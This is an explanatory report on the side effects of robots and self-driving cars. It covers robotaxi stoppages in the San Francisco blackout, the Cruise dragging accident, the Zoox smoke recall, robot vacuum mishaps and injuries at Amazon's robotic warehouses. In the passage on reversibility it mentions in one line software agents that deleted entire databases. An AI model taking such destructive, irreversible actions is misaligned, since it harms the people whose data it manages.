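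One cause may also make many units fail together. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots receive an update that makes them mistake wet leaves for a solid obstacle. On the first stormy day of autumn, they all stop and block the pavement for wheelchair users across the city. A blackout in December 2025 similarly left driverless cars stuck across San Francisco.

This kind of failure doesn't show up in averages. If each of 1,000 robots has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of stopping in a given hour, an average of one stops per hour. The average is the same if there is instead a one-in-1,000 chance each hour that all of them stop at once, but a repair crew that can handle one stopped robot an hour can't handle 1,000 together. The false-braking calculation has the same weakness, because it assumes events are independent.

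Finally, a side effect can lead to the suspension of a service. Suppose a town replaces its night bus with robotaxis, then takes them off the road for two months because they drive over fire hoses. Hospital staff on the night shift now have no way to get home. The service is unreliable for the people who depended on it, even though every car still works. Saisubramanian and colleagues expect that redesigning a system's reward would probably also require suspending the system while developers test the new version.

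### Why a rare event becomes a daily one

Suppose a side effect occurs once in 10,000 trips and each car makes 20 trips a day. One car then causes the side effect once every 500 days on average, so an owner who keeps the car for a year may never see it. A fleet of 1,000 cars makes 20,000 trips a day and causes it an average of twice a day, or 730 times a year.

A city's fire department has to deal with every event, whatever the rate per trip. The large fleet causes more events than the single car, even though its cars are no worse and 99.99% of their trips are free of the problem.

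A company that tests ten cars for 30 days makes only 6,000 trips and has about a 55% chance of seeing no event. It might then expand to 1,000 cars and have its first event the same day.

### How severity and reversibility change the ranking

How much a side effect matters depends on its severity as well as its frequency. ISO/IEC define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. The table below applies this definition to three side effects of the 1,000-car fleet, which makes 7.3 million trips a year. The rates and hours are made up, and the hours are a crude measure of how much each event harms people.

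| Side effect | Rate | Events a year | Hours lost per event | Hours lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splashed pedestrian | 1 in 1,000 trips | 7,300 | 0.5 | 3,650 |
| Blocked street | 1 in 10,000 trips | 730 | 10 | 7,300 |
| Permanent injury | 1 in 10 million trips | 0.73 | 50,000 | 36,500 |

Splashes are the most common of the three side effects but do the least total harm, while injuries are the rarest and do the most. If the true rate of injuries were instead one in 100 million trips, they would account for 3,650 hours of harm a year, half as much as blocked streets. The fleet would take about 500 days to cause one injury at the higher rate and more than 13 years at the lower one, so the company would have to rank its risks long before it knew which rate was right.

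Averages can also hide how severe errors of a single type are. *When and How Severely* (2026) studies how sensor noise affects AI models that plan a car's path. It notes that two kinds of disturbance can cause the same average error but different amounts of risk, because one may cause mostly small deviations while the other causes severe ones more often. The paper therefore gives them different safety ratings.

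Reversibility matters because irreversible harm accumulates. Suppose a household robot scuffs a wall every week and breaks an heirloom every two years. After ten years, a family that repaints has clean walls and five broken heirlooms. An effect may also be reversible only for a limited time. Software agents have deleted entire databases, and a deleted database can be restored from a backup only if somebody notices the deletion before the backup expires.

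### Should severe harm always come first?

Saisubramanian and colleagues argue in their 2021 survey that it is "equally important" to address side effects that are significant but not catastrophic. They reason that developers already design and test AI systems carefully to prevent catastrophes. Moderate side effects are more common, but people often overlook them, particularly if the only remedy is to withdraw the product and build a new version.

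If developers haven't dealt with catastrophic failures, the case for giving moderate ones equal attention is weaker. The claim that careful testing deals with catastrophic failures looks too optimistic, since Koopman and Widen list robotaxis that crashed into a fire truck and a bus. The case for equal attention also lacks figures for how often either kind of failure occurs.

A better argument is that moderate effects sometimes turn into severe ones. The fleet in the table blocks a street 730 times a year. If one blockage in 500 delays an ambulance, the fleet delays about three ambulances every two years, more often than it directly causes a permanent injury. Frequent effects are also easier to study, because a company can tell within weeks whether a fix has worked.

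The opposing view is that safety work should put severe harm first. NIST holds that risks of serious injury or death call for "the most urgent prioritization" and the most thorough risk management. One reason for this view is that many people wouldn't accept the table's arithmetic, in which 100,000 splashes, at half an hour each, are as bad as one permanent injury. Another is that fixing a moderate effect can increase a severe risk. If engineers make a car less likely to stop, it will block fewer streets but may hit more pedestrians.

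NIST's rule is better when the two goals compete for the same engineers or require conflicting designs, and "equally important" is too strong in those cases. But many repairs don't involve such a conflict. Slowing down for puddles when pedestrians are nearby probably doesn't make a car more likely to hit a pedestrian, so there is no good reason to delay that repair until every rare hazard is solved.

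Deciding which effects are moderate is the harder problem. The method that Saisubramanian and colleagues developed isn't meant for safety-critical effects, because it puts the assigned task first, so a developer has to judge how severe an effect is before choosing a remedy. The severity of blocking a street may depend on whether an ambulance needs that street, which the developer can't know in advance.

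## How do self-driving cars endanger or obstruct others while doing their own task?

Self-driving cars usually obstruct other people by stopping. A human driver who comes to a dark traffic light or a street full of smoke slows down, looks around and works out what to do. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so its designers must decide beforehand what it should do when its software can't find a safe way forward. They normally have it stop, which may be safe for the passenger but leave the car in someone else's way.

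### What a robotaxi does when it is unsure

The mildest response is to slow down, which gives the sensors more time. If the software still can't choose a course, it sends a request to remote assistance, a team of people who can view the car's surroundings on a screen. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, calls its team "fleet response". Its agents answer queries from the software about a particular situation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

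A remote agent who answers a question isn't driving the car. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains the legal difference between a remote assistant, who gives the car information, advice or a new goal, and a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving in real time.

If the car can't continue, it tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The kind of stop depends on what the car can still do. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, ranked malfunctions on a five-level scale. At the first two levels, the car could finish its shift or its trip. At level 3, it pulled over. At level 4, it slowed gradually while avoiding places like intersections, and at level 5, it stopped quickly in its lane and switched on its hazard lights.

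This order makes sense for a car that is losing its ability to drive, because a stationary car can't run into anything, which protects the passenger and anyone in front. But drivers behind have to brake or swerve, and an ambulance may not get through. If the car moves again to find a better place to stop, it can also hurt someone beside or underneath it. A company that counts only its own cars' collisions will see the benefit of stopping but miss much of the harm.

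### Does any stop count as minimal risk?

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE J3016, an engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk doesn't have to be minimal in any objective sense. The standard requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and it states that safety is not its subject. A car that stops in the middle of an intersection could arguably qualify.

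In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a stop should have to meet a minimum standard before it counts as a minimal risk condition. He applies this to cars waiting for remote assistance. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits, he would class it as level 4, where the system deals with its own failures. If it simply pauses in a busy lane in a way a human driver wouldn't, he thinks it is arguably level 3. A level 3 system relies on a person to take over, and a robotaxi has no such person on board.

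Smith's proposed floor would still allow a car to stop in its lane, which is sometimes necessary. If a car's sensors fail on a bridge with no shoulder, for example, that may be the best it can do. The floor would only prevent the company from calling that stop a minimal risk condition. California's 2026 rules already make a similar distinction by requiring companies to explain both how their cars reach a minimal risk condition and how they make a controlled stop when they can't reach one. Smith's proposal seems right because the current name implies that someone has compared the risks of the available stops, including the risks to other people, and the definition doesn't require that comparison.

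### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark on major roads. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

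Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car at a dark traffic signal sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that its choice was safe. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

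Videos showed some cars stopped short of an intersection with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle, so that drivers had to swerve around them. Tyler Cervini, who lives in the Mission District, told reporters that five Waymos had crowded the intersection outside his apartment. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on March 2, 2026. According to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of the cars themselves. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. According to the California State Assembly,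 emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one of those calls.

SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, while the Assembly's paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The count of stops is more plausible, because Fortune reported that Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, and one car can stop several times. Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate, because some of the stops may have happened in traffic jams far from any dark signal.

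Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. That is probably true of the city as a whole, since human drivers get stuck at dark signals too. At the hearing, its representatives apologized for the disruption but declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff the company has for its fleet. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out how much of the jam Waymo's cars caused.

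The blackout produced side effects in both senses, though the distinction would have made no difference to a delayed ambulance crew. Waymo says most active trips reached their destination. A car that held up an ambulance and then delivered its passenger caused a side effect in the narrow sense, because it completed its own task. A car that someone had to retrieve by hand failed at its task, so blocking the street was a side effect only in the broad sense.

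### Why the answers came so late

A queue can grow very quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose that 20 remote assistants each take two minutes per request, so that together they answer 600 an hour. On a normal evening, 500 requests arrive each hour and cars hardly wait. Then the lights go out, and 1,000 arrive each hour. After the first hour, the assistants have answered 600 requests and 400 cars are still waiting. If the assistants answer in order of arrival, the next car has to wait for

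400 / 600 = 0.67 hours, or 40 minutes.

These numbers are made up, and the match with the ambulance's delay is a coincidence, but they show how a system that works well on most days can fail badly on one. When demand doubled, the wait went from almost nothing to 40 minutes. After a second hour at the same rate, it would be 80 minutes. If requests instead fell back to 500 an hour after the first hour, the assistants would reduce the backlog by only 100 an hour and would need another four hours to clear it.

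Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who wrote *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, told reporters that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars started having problems. The example supports this, because a pause after 15 minutes would leave 100 requests in the queue, which the assistants could clear in 10 minutes if no more came in. In practice, some new requests would still come in, because the cars on the road would have to find somewhere to park.

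The order in which companies answer robotaxis' requests also matters. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the blackout. If car A is stuck in an intersection with B, C and D behind it, answering A's request may free all four, while answering D's frees none. Smith suspects that robotaxi companies lack good systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many to handle. Waymo told the hearing that it has since created a kind of triage for operational problems.

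Smith's two other possible explanations were that the blackout had cut the cars' wireless connections and that the cars' software had rejected the assistants' advice. He wrote this before Waymo published its account. The backlog Waymo describes fits the overloaded queue best, but there could also have been network trouble on particular streets.

Koopman called this an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He said the company couldn't deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once. He seems right that the cars did what their designers intended. But the cars and the remote staff form one system, and the software generated the requests that overwhelmed the staff. ISO 21448 also covers such staff. Under that standard, a design seems to have an insufficiency of specification if it refers doubtful intersections to a person without allowing for how many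 cars may need help at once.

Waymo's main technical remedy is to give its cars information about power outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for human help, but each request also let a person check the car's decision. Removing that check is harmless only if the person nearly always agreed with the car, and Waymo's account doesn't include how often they agreed.

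Koopman worries more about an earthquake. A blackout leaves most streets open, so an ambulance may be able to get around the stopped cars. After an earthquake, rubble may block the other routes, and far more people may need an ambulance. The phone network may also be down, in which case no number of remote assistants could help.

### Emergency scenes

On July 8, 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), sent a letter to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Over the previous several months, the agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter doesn't name companies or give incident rates.

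NHTSA calls the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a functional insufficiency, and adds that these scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases". A car can have a functional insufficiency without a broken part, and a large fleet will routinely encounter fires in the road. A developer therefore can't excuse such an event by saying that nothing was broken or that the situation was too unusual to design for.

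The letter covers side effects in both the narrow and the broad sense. A car that blocks an ambulance while carrying its passenger across town causes a side effect in the narrow sense. If a car drives past flares into a fire scene, the harm it does is a side effect only in the broad sense, because the car has missed something any competent driver should notice.

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox filed a recall on the day of the letter. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox robotaxi came to heavy smoke on June 20, 2026. The smoke hid an active fire scene, and nobody had put out cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed out, and first responders placed cones across two of the three lanes. The report doesn't give the location, but The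 Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places it in Las Vegas.

Zoox found no injuries and no other similar events in its records. It still recalled the software on all 105 of its cars that had run it on public roads since April 23, and estimated that 100% of them had the defect. This is reasonable because every car had the same software and would presumably have handled the smoke in the same way. A single event can therefore reveal a weakness in a whole fleet, while a single mistake by a human driver seldom reveals a weakness shared by other drivers.

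The letter probably didn't cause the recall, although the two came out together. Zoox's safety committee had decided on the recall the day before, after about two weeks of talks with NHTSA. In its first filing, Zoox described a temporary measure that strengthened its existing efforts to keep cars away from active fires. Zoox released new software to the fleet on July 15.

The smoke case is a side effect in the broad sense. The car failed to recognize a hazard on its route, and it had no passenger. Remote assistance worked in this case. One car needed help, a remote worker was free to give it, and the car backed out. But the worker couldn't have kept the car out of the smoke, because it had already driven in.

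### Waymos in the Fourth of July traffic

San Francisco had another mass stoppage on July 4, 2026, four days before NHTSA's letter. After the evening's fireworks, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park in the city. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), which reported no injuries.

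NBC Palm Springs' *Waymo Robotaxis Face New Scrutiny After Fourth of July Incidents* (2026) reports that witnesses saw some passengers get out of the trapped cars and leave. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger filmed her Waymo as it drove over illegal fireworks in the street. She said it didn't appear to slow down or react.

People disagree about whether the robotaxis caused the jam or were caught in it. In a letter quoted by KQED, the mayor wrote that autonomous vehicles got stuck in travel lanes, blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill, trapping the city's shuttle buses. But KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* describes other problems that evening. The city's transport agency had planned dedicated bus lanes on one street, but the plan fell through. An emergency blocked an express bus lane on another street for part of the evening. A man who cycled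 across the city said he saw no traffic control.

Both accounts could be partly right. Crowds leaving a fireworks show would have caused a jam without any robotaxis, and a car that loses power in a travel lane makes an existing jam worse. The eyewitness reports establish that the cars stood still and that some lost power, but not how bad the jam would have been without them.

The flat batteries are a new problem. In the December blackout, a stopped car could in principle drive off once remote staff answered its request. A car that runs out of power in a long jam can't, however quickly staff respond. It needs a truck, which has to get through the same jam. Waymo's December update would have done little to help, because it dealt with blackouts.

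A robotaxi that queues among hundreds of human drivers causes no special kind of side effect. The cars that needed a tow truck had failed at their own trips, so their blocking of lanes was a side effect in the broad sense. The firework incident was also one, since a careful driver would have avoided it.

### Why the Cruise car moved again

A self-driving car can cause problems by staying still, as in the blackout, or by moving again after it stops, as in the worst accident in Cruise's history.

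On the evening of October 2, 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed a street against the signal and paused partway, with oncoming traffic ahead of her. A Nissan driven by a human hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi with no passengers. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and published a redacted copy of its analysis (Cruise, 2024). The main events are listed below, with times measured from the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

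| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again |
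| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi reaches its final position |

Exponent traced the second movement to a chain of errors:

1. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so close to the car that its body hid most of her from its lidars, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only a raised leg was in their view.
2. The collision software used the latest tracking data to work out where the impact had occurred. The data put her beside the car, so the software registered a side impact instead of a frontal one.
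3. Cruise had specified a milder response for this kind of side impact. Instead of making an emergency stop and staying there, the car was to pull over in the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane labeled wrongly, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another.
5. The car reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. Her body resisted the movement, and the left rear wheel got out of step with the others. The software treated this as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car.

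None of these steps involved recognizing a person under the car. A check that monitored the wheels finally stopped it. Without that check, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet, according to the investigation reports Koopman analyzed.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. Koopman concludes that developers need to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. Better object recognition alone might not have been enough, because the error that mattered was about where the pedestrian was. The software also had trouble classifying her in the last second, but Exponent says this didn't affect what the car did after the collision, since Cruise's collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

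Exponent and Koopman disagree more about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided it entirely only by sending a braking command the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane, and judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the danger was visible earlier. The car's predictions 4.8 seconds before impact had the Nissan and the pedestrian on paths consistent with a collision, but the software didn't consider what would happen after one. The car had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived.

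Comparing the car with a reasonable human driver helps to decide who was to blame. Koopman's objection is more useful to an engineer, because a slower car would have had more time to react, whoever was at fault. Exponent agrees with Koopman about the dragging, accepting that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

Cruise designed its cars to move after a collision so that they could reach a minimal risk condition away from active traffic, which is normally a good idea. Koopman suggests that public criticism may also have influenced this design, because stranded robotaxis had previously blocked traffic and attracted a lot of publicity, but he doesn't claim to have found evidence of this in Cruise's records. San Francisco officials had indeed complained about blocked lanes in January 2023, and that August, after more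 blockages and a collision with a fire truck, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision, even if it blocks the road. The Cruise car stood still for only a twentieth of a second before it began pulling over, and it was already doing so when remote staff connected, within five seconds of the impact. Collisions are far rarer than confusing intersections, so a rule that makes cars wait after them would add few requests for assistance on an ordinary day. The rule may look unattractive after the San Francisco blackout, but the harm it could prevent is much worse than a traffic delay.

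Cruise's report to NHTSA the next day left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. The firm blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, but found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead officials. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

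This conduct helps explain why California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the accident. Koopman thinks it was arguably the main reason the company had to shut down its operations. But it doesn't explain why the car moved. A completely honest company could have written the same collision software, so the suspension is a poor measure of how dangerous the car was.

Cruise paid for Exponent's analysis and supplied the data, and the public version leaves out much of the technical detail. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. Even so, the account of the second movement is fairly convincing because it is unfavorable to Cruise.

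The dragging is a side effect in the broad sense, since avoiding people is a central part of driving. But it resembles the narrow kind in that the car caused the harm by carrying out a maneuver its designers had added for safety.

### Hard braking and rear-end collisions

A car can endanger the people behind it before it comes to a stop. Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 30 mph, or 13.4 meters per second, with another car 10 meters behind. The robotaxi brakes for a plastic bag at 5 meters per second squared and stops in 18 meters. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and travels 20 meters before braking. That leaves 8 meters to stop, which would take a deceleration of more than 11 meters per second squared. Ordinary tires on a dry road usually can't brake that hard, so the second car hits the robotaxi.

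If the robotaxi had braked half as hard, it would have needed 36 meters to stop, and the driver behind could have avoided the collision by braking moderately, at about 3.5 meters per second squared. But the software has to set the braking force before it has reliably identified the object as a bag or a child.

A robotaxi that brakes for things other drivers ignore will be hit from behind more often, because some drivers follow too closely. The driver behind would probably get the blame. NHTSA investigated Cruise over complaints of inappropriate hard braking, after several rear-end collisions. It closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise issued a software recall.

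The California State Assembly cites a study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, which found that 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This high share doesn't show that hard braking caused the collisions, since some of the cars may have been waiting at a red light when another driver hit them. The share also doesn't measure how often crashes happen. If robotaxis had as many rear-end collisions as human drivers but half as many crashes of every other kind, rear-end collisions would make up a larger share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes, even though the robotaxis were safer.

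California's new rules will provide more direct data on hard braking. Companies have to report each time a car slows by at least 3 meters per second while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. Each report must include the location and the type of object that triggered the braking, so an engineer could count how often cars brake hard for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

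However, the requirement applies only to vehicles with a testing permit, and only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The limit on the street where the Cruise accident happened was 25 mph. A robotaxi in commercial service could therefore brake hard for no reason on such a street every day without triggering a report. It helps that the rules don't require a crash for an event to be reportable, because a driver who swerves to avoid the robotaxi may hit someone else while the robotaxi continues its trip.

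That last event would be a side effect in the narrow sense, since the passenger arrives and the damage is behind the car. A rear-end collision would also be a narrow side effect if the robotaxi had correctly braked for a child and could still finish the trip. If it had braked because it mistook a plastic bag for a solid obstacle, the collision would be a side effect in the broad sense, because the robotaxi's driving was at fault.

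## What side effects do robots cause in homes, warehouses and on pavements?

A robot vacuum is too slow and light to cause the kind of harm the Cruise car did. But it often runs while its owners are asleep or out, so a side effect can continue for hours before anyone notices.

### Two accidents with robot vacuums

In August 2016, Jesse Newton of Little Rock, Arkansas, wrote on Facebook that his Roomba, iRobot's robot vacuum, had spread dog faeces across his home overnight. The family's puppy had defecated in the living room after everyone went to bed, and the Roomba began its scheduled run at 1:30 a.m., according to ABC13's *Man shares horrifying tale after Roomba vacuum tracks poop across home* (2016). It drove into the faeces and kept cleaning. Newton discovered the mess at about 3 a.m., when his four-year-old son woke up. NBC New York reported that the trail was 25 feet long.

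Robot vacuums of that period had sensors for obstacles and stairs and could scan for dirt (Crowe, 2015, *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*). The Roomba's task was to cover the floor and pick up what it found, but its designers had built it for dust and small debris. Splinter reports that it neither detected the waste nor picked it up. After the first contact, every further meter of cleaning made the house dirtier, and the robot had no information indicating that it should stop.

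The smear was a side effect in the narrow sense if the Roomba's task was to drive over the whole floor, but a failure if the task was to leave the floor cleaner. Its owner would want a cleaner floor, but a robot without a sensor for cleanliness can only check whether it has covered the floor.

Gizmodo cites another owner who said that what happened to Newton had happened to her between five and ten times in two years. An iRobot spokesman said that "with animals anything can happen." The problem is rare across all homes but common in homes with a pet that isn't house-trained, so a company that tested mainly in homes without pets would have seen little of it.

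iRobot's later remedy was to give the robot a way to see the waste. Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* describes the Roomba j7+, which uses a camera and machine learning to recognize solid pet waste and steer around it. The company backed this with a guarantee, which suggests it was fairly confident. The fix covers one kind of mess, though. A robot that has learned to recognize dog waste may still drive through spilled paint. Owners also depend on the company to keep such features working, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, although Fortune told them that their vacuums should still run.

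The other well-known accident happened in Changwon, South Korea, in early 2015. A 52-year-old woman was sleeping on the floor when her robot vacuum sucked in her hair. "I looked for the power switch, but the machine kept running," she told a television network, according to CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015). TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) reports that the vacuum stopped after about a minute, but an emergency crew still had to free her. She lost some hair but was not seriously injured.

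The Register's *Robot vacuum cleaner EATS WOMAN* (2015) found no indication that the machine had done anything except follow its programming. It was designed to pick up dirt, which loose hair on a floor usually is, and it had no way to detect that this hair was attached to someone. A camera might have helped, but a cheaper safeguard would be a brush motor that cuts out when it meets unusual resistance. It wouldn't need to recognize hair, just as the wheel check that finally stopped the Cruise car didn't need to recognize a person.

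Both stories have picked up errors in retelling. Saisubramanian and colleagues place the 2016 Arkansas case in Florida, and they call the machine that caught hair in South Korea a Roomba, although iRobot told Crowe that it wasn't one of its models. The same group has a public collection of cases at Oregon State University. The group wants the collection to show which assumptions in side-effect research are realistic, and to replace simple grid worlds with real test cases. The two vacuum cases still suit that purpose, because the lesson for a designer doesn't depend on the location or brand. Anyone comparing manufacturers would need to go back to the original reports.

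### How warehouse robots change the pace of work

In a conventional warehouse, workers walk between shelves to collect the items for each order. In many of Amazon's newer warehouses, mobile robots carry the shelves to workers who stand at a station. This removes most of the walking and some of the heavy lifting. It also removes the pauses between items, so a worker can end up reaching, bending and twisting far more often in an hour.

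Amazon raised its targets accordingly. Carrier Management (2020), citing an investigation by the news organization Reveal, reports that workers in traditional warehouses had to grab and scan about 100 items an hour, while those in warehouses with robots had to handle as many as 400. Workers know how they compare with the target because they scan a badge to log in and then scan each item. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), an interview study, describes how the system turns these scans into a productivity rate for each worker. The study calls this rate a constant reminder of the expected pace.

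Warehouse robots can harm workers without touching them. Suppose a worker makes 100 picks an hour and each one strains the back a little, which adds up to 800 small strains in an eight-hour shift. If robots raise the pace to 400 picks an hour, the total is 3,200, and the worker has the same night to recover.

The best evidence on whether this happens comes from *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), which compared injuries at robotic and conventional Amazon sites. The data covered more than 140 US warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

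George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, make people miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often put people on lighter duties but don't keep them at home.

Whether the total goes up or down depends on the mix. If a conventional site has *S* severe and *N* non-severe injuries a year, a similar robotic site would have

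0.6*S* + 1.77*N*

This is more than *S* + *N* whenever *N* is greater than about half of *S*. With made-up figures of 40 severe and 20 non-severe injuries, the total falls slightly, from 60 to about 59. With 20 severe and 40 non-severe, it rises from 60 to about 83. Neither total shows whether workers are better off, because a broken leg and a sprained wrist each count as one injury.

Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to the faster pace. The increase was especially sharp in busy periods such as the winter holidays and Amazon's annual Prime Day sale. This supports their explanation, because injuries caused only by the layout of the stations would probably be less closely linked to demand. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites called the work less exhausting, but some reported pick rates two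 to three times as high as at other sites, and some described burnout or "zoning out".

The study has limits. Amazon presumably didn't choose at random which warehouses got robots, so warehouses with and without them may differ in age, size or the goods they handle. The data end in 2020, before Amazon introduced some of its current robots. Amazon also keeps the injury records itself, and they omit minor strains that workers don't report or that on-site first aid staff treat without recording. Serious injuries such as broken legs are less likely to be missed. If underreporting was equally common at both kinds of warehouse, the 77% would still be about right.

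### Amazon's reply

Amazon says its robots make work safer. Its figures for 2022, reported by GeekWire, show 15% fewer recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) at its robotic sites than at its other sites, and 18% fewer injuries that led to lost working time. But for 2016 to 2019, Reveal found that serious injuries were 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses, according to Engadget.

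Some of this disagreement is probably about what counts as a "serious" injury. Critics often use the DART rate, which counts injuries that lead to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. Amazon objects that this isn't a measure of serious injuries and prefers the lost-time rate, which counts only injuries that keep people away from work. A worker who strains her back and moves to light duty raises the DART rate but not the lost-time rate. Burtch and colleagues found that robots were associated with more injuries of this kind and fewer that keep people away from work, so each side can choose a measure that supports it.

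However, definitions don't fully explain the discrepancy. The 40% and 77% figures would produce a 15% fall in all injuries only if nearly four fifths of the injuries at conventional sites were severe, which seems unlikely given how common sprains are. Perhaps Amazon's robotic sites improved after 2020, or the company's comparison reflects other differences between the sites. If its conventional warehouses handle heavier goods, for example, they would have more injuries whether or not robots help.

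Amazon reports that its worldwide rate of recordable injuries fell 43% in the six years to 2025, and its lost-time rate fell 70%. Strains and sprains still make up more than half of its recordable injuries. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, calculates in *Failure To Deliver* (2025) that Amazon's US warehouses had a 66% higher injury rate in 2024 than other companies' warehouses. That comparison is a fair criticism of Amazon, but it doesn't isolate the effect of robots, because Amazon differs from its competitors in many other ways.

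*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, describes an internal Amazon study called Project Elderwand. The study set an upper limit on how many items a worker could pick without raising the risk of back injury, and found that workers regularly exceeded it. According to the committee's staff, Amazon declined to impose the limit and kept using short breaks that had shown no effect on such injuries. Supply Chain Digest (2025) also links back injuries to the number of items workers took from robotic storage units during a shift.

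The committee's staff wrote as critics and had only 285 documents from Amazon. Amazon has consistently challenged the methods of unfavorable studies and their comparisons with other companies, but an internal study is harder to dismiss as the work of opponents.

The robots bring the shelves, but managers set the targets. If Amazon had kept the target at 100 items an hour, workers could have kept their old pace, so better robot software alone wouldn't help much. But the company bought the robots largely for the extra output, so it makes little sense to assess them as if the targets had stayed the same. The system that fills the orders includes the robots, the scanners, the targets and the people. It does its task very well but damages some workers' backs. That fits the narrow sense of a side effect, although Amazon could no longer call the effect unforeseen after Project Elderwand.

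### Delivery robots on the pavement

Delivery robots about the size of a picnic cooler carry meals and groceries along pavements in many cities. They usually move at walking pace and stop when something is in their way. As with robotaxis, stopping protects whoever is in front but can obstruct other people.

Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, wrote in CityLab in 2019 that a robot had blocked her way as she crossed a busy street. It had stopped on the curb ramp she needed to get off the road, and the traffic light was about to change. The university paused the robots' trial after her complaint. Someone on foot could have stepped onto the curb beside the robot.

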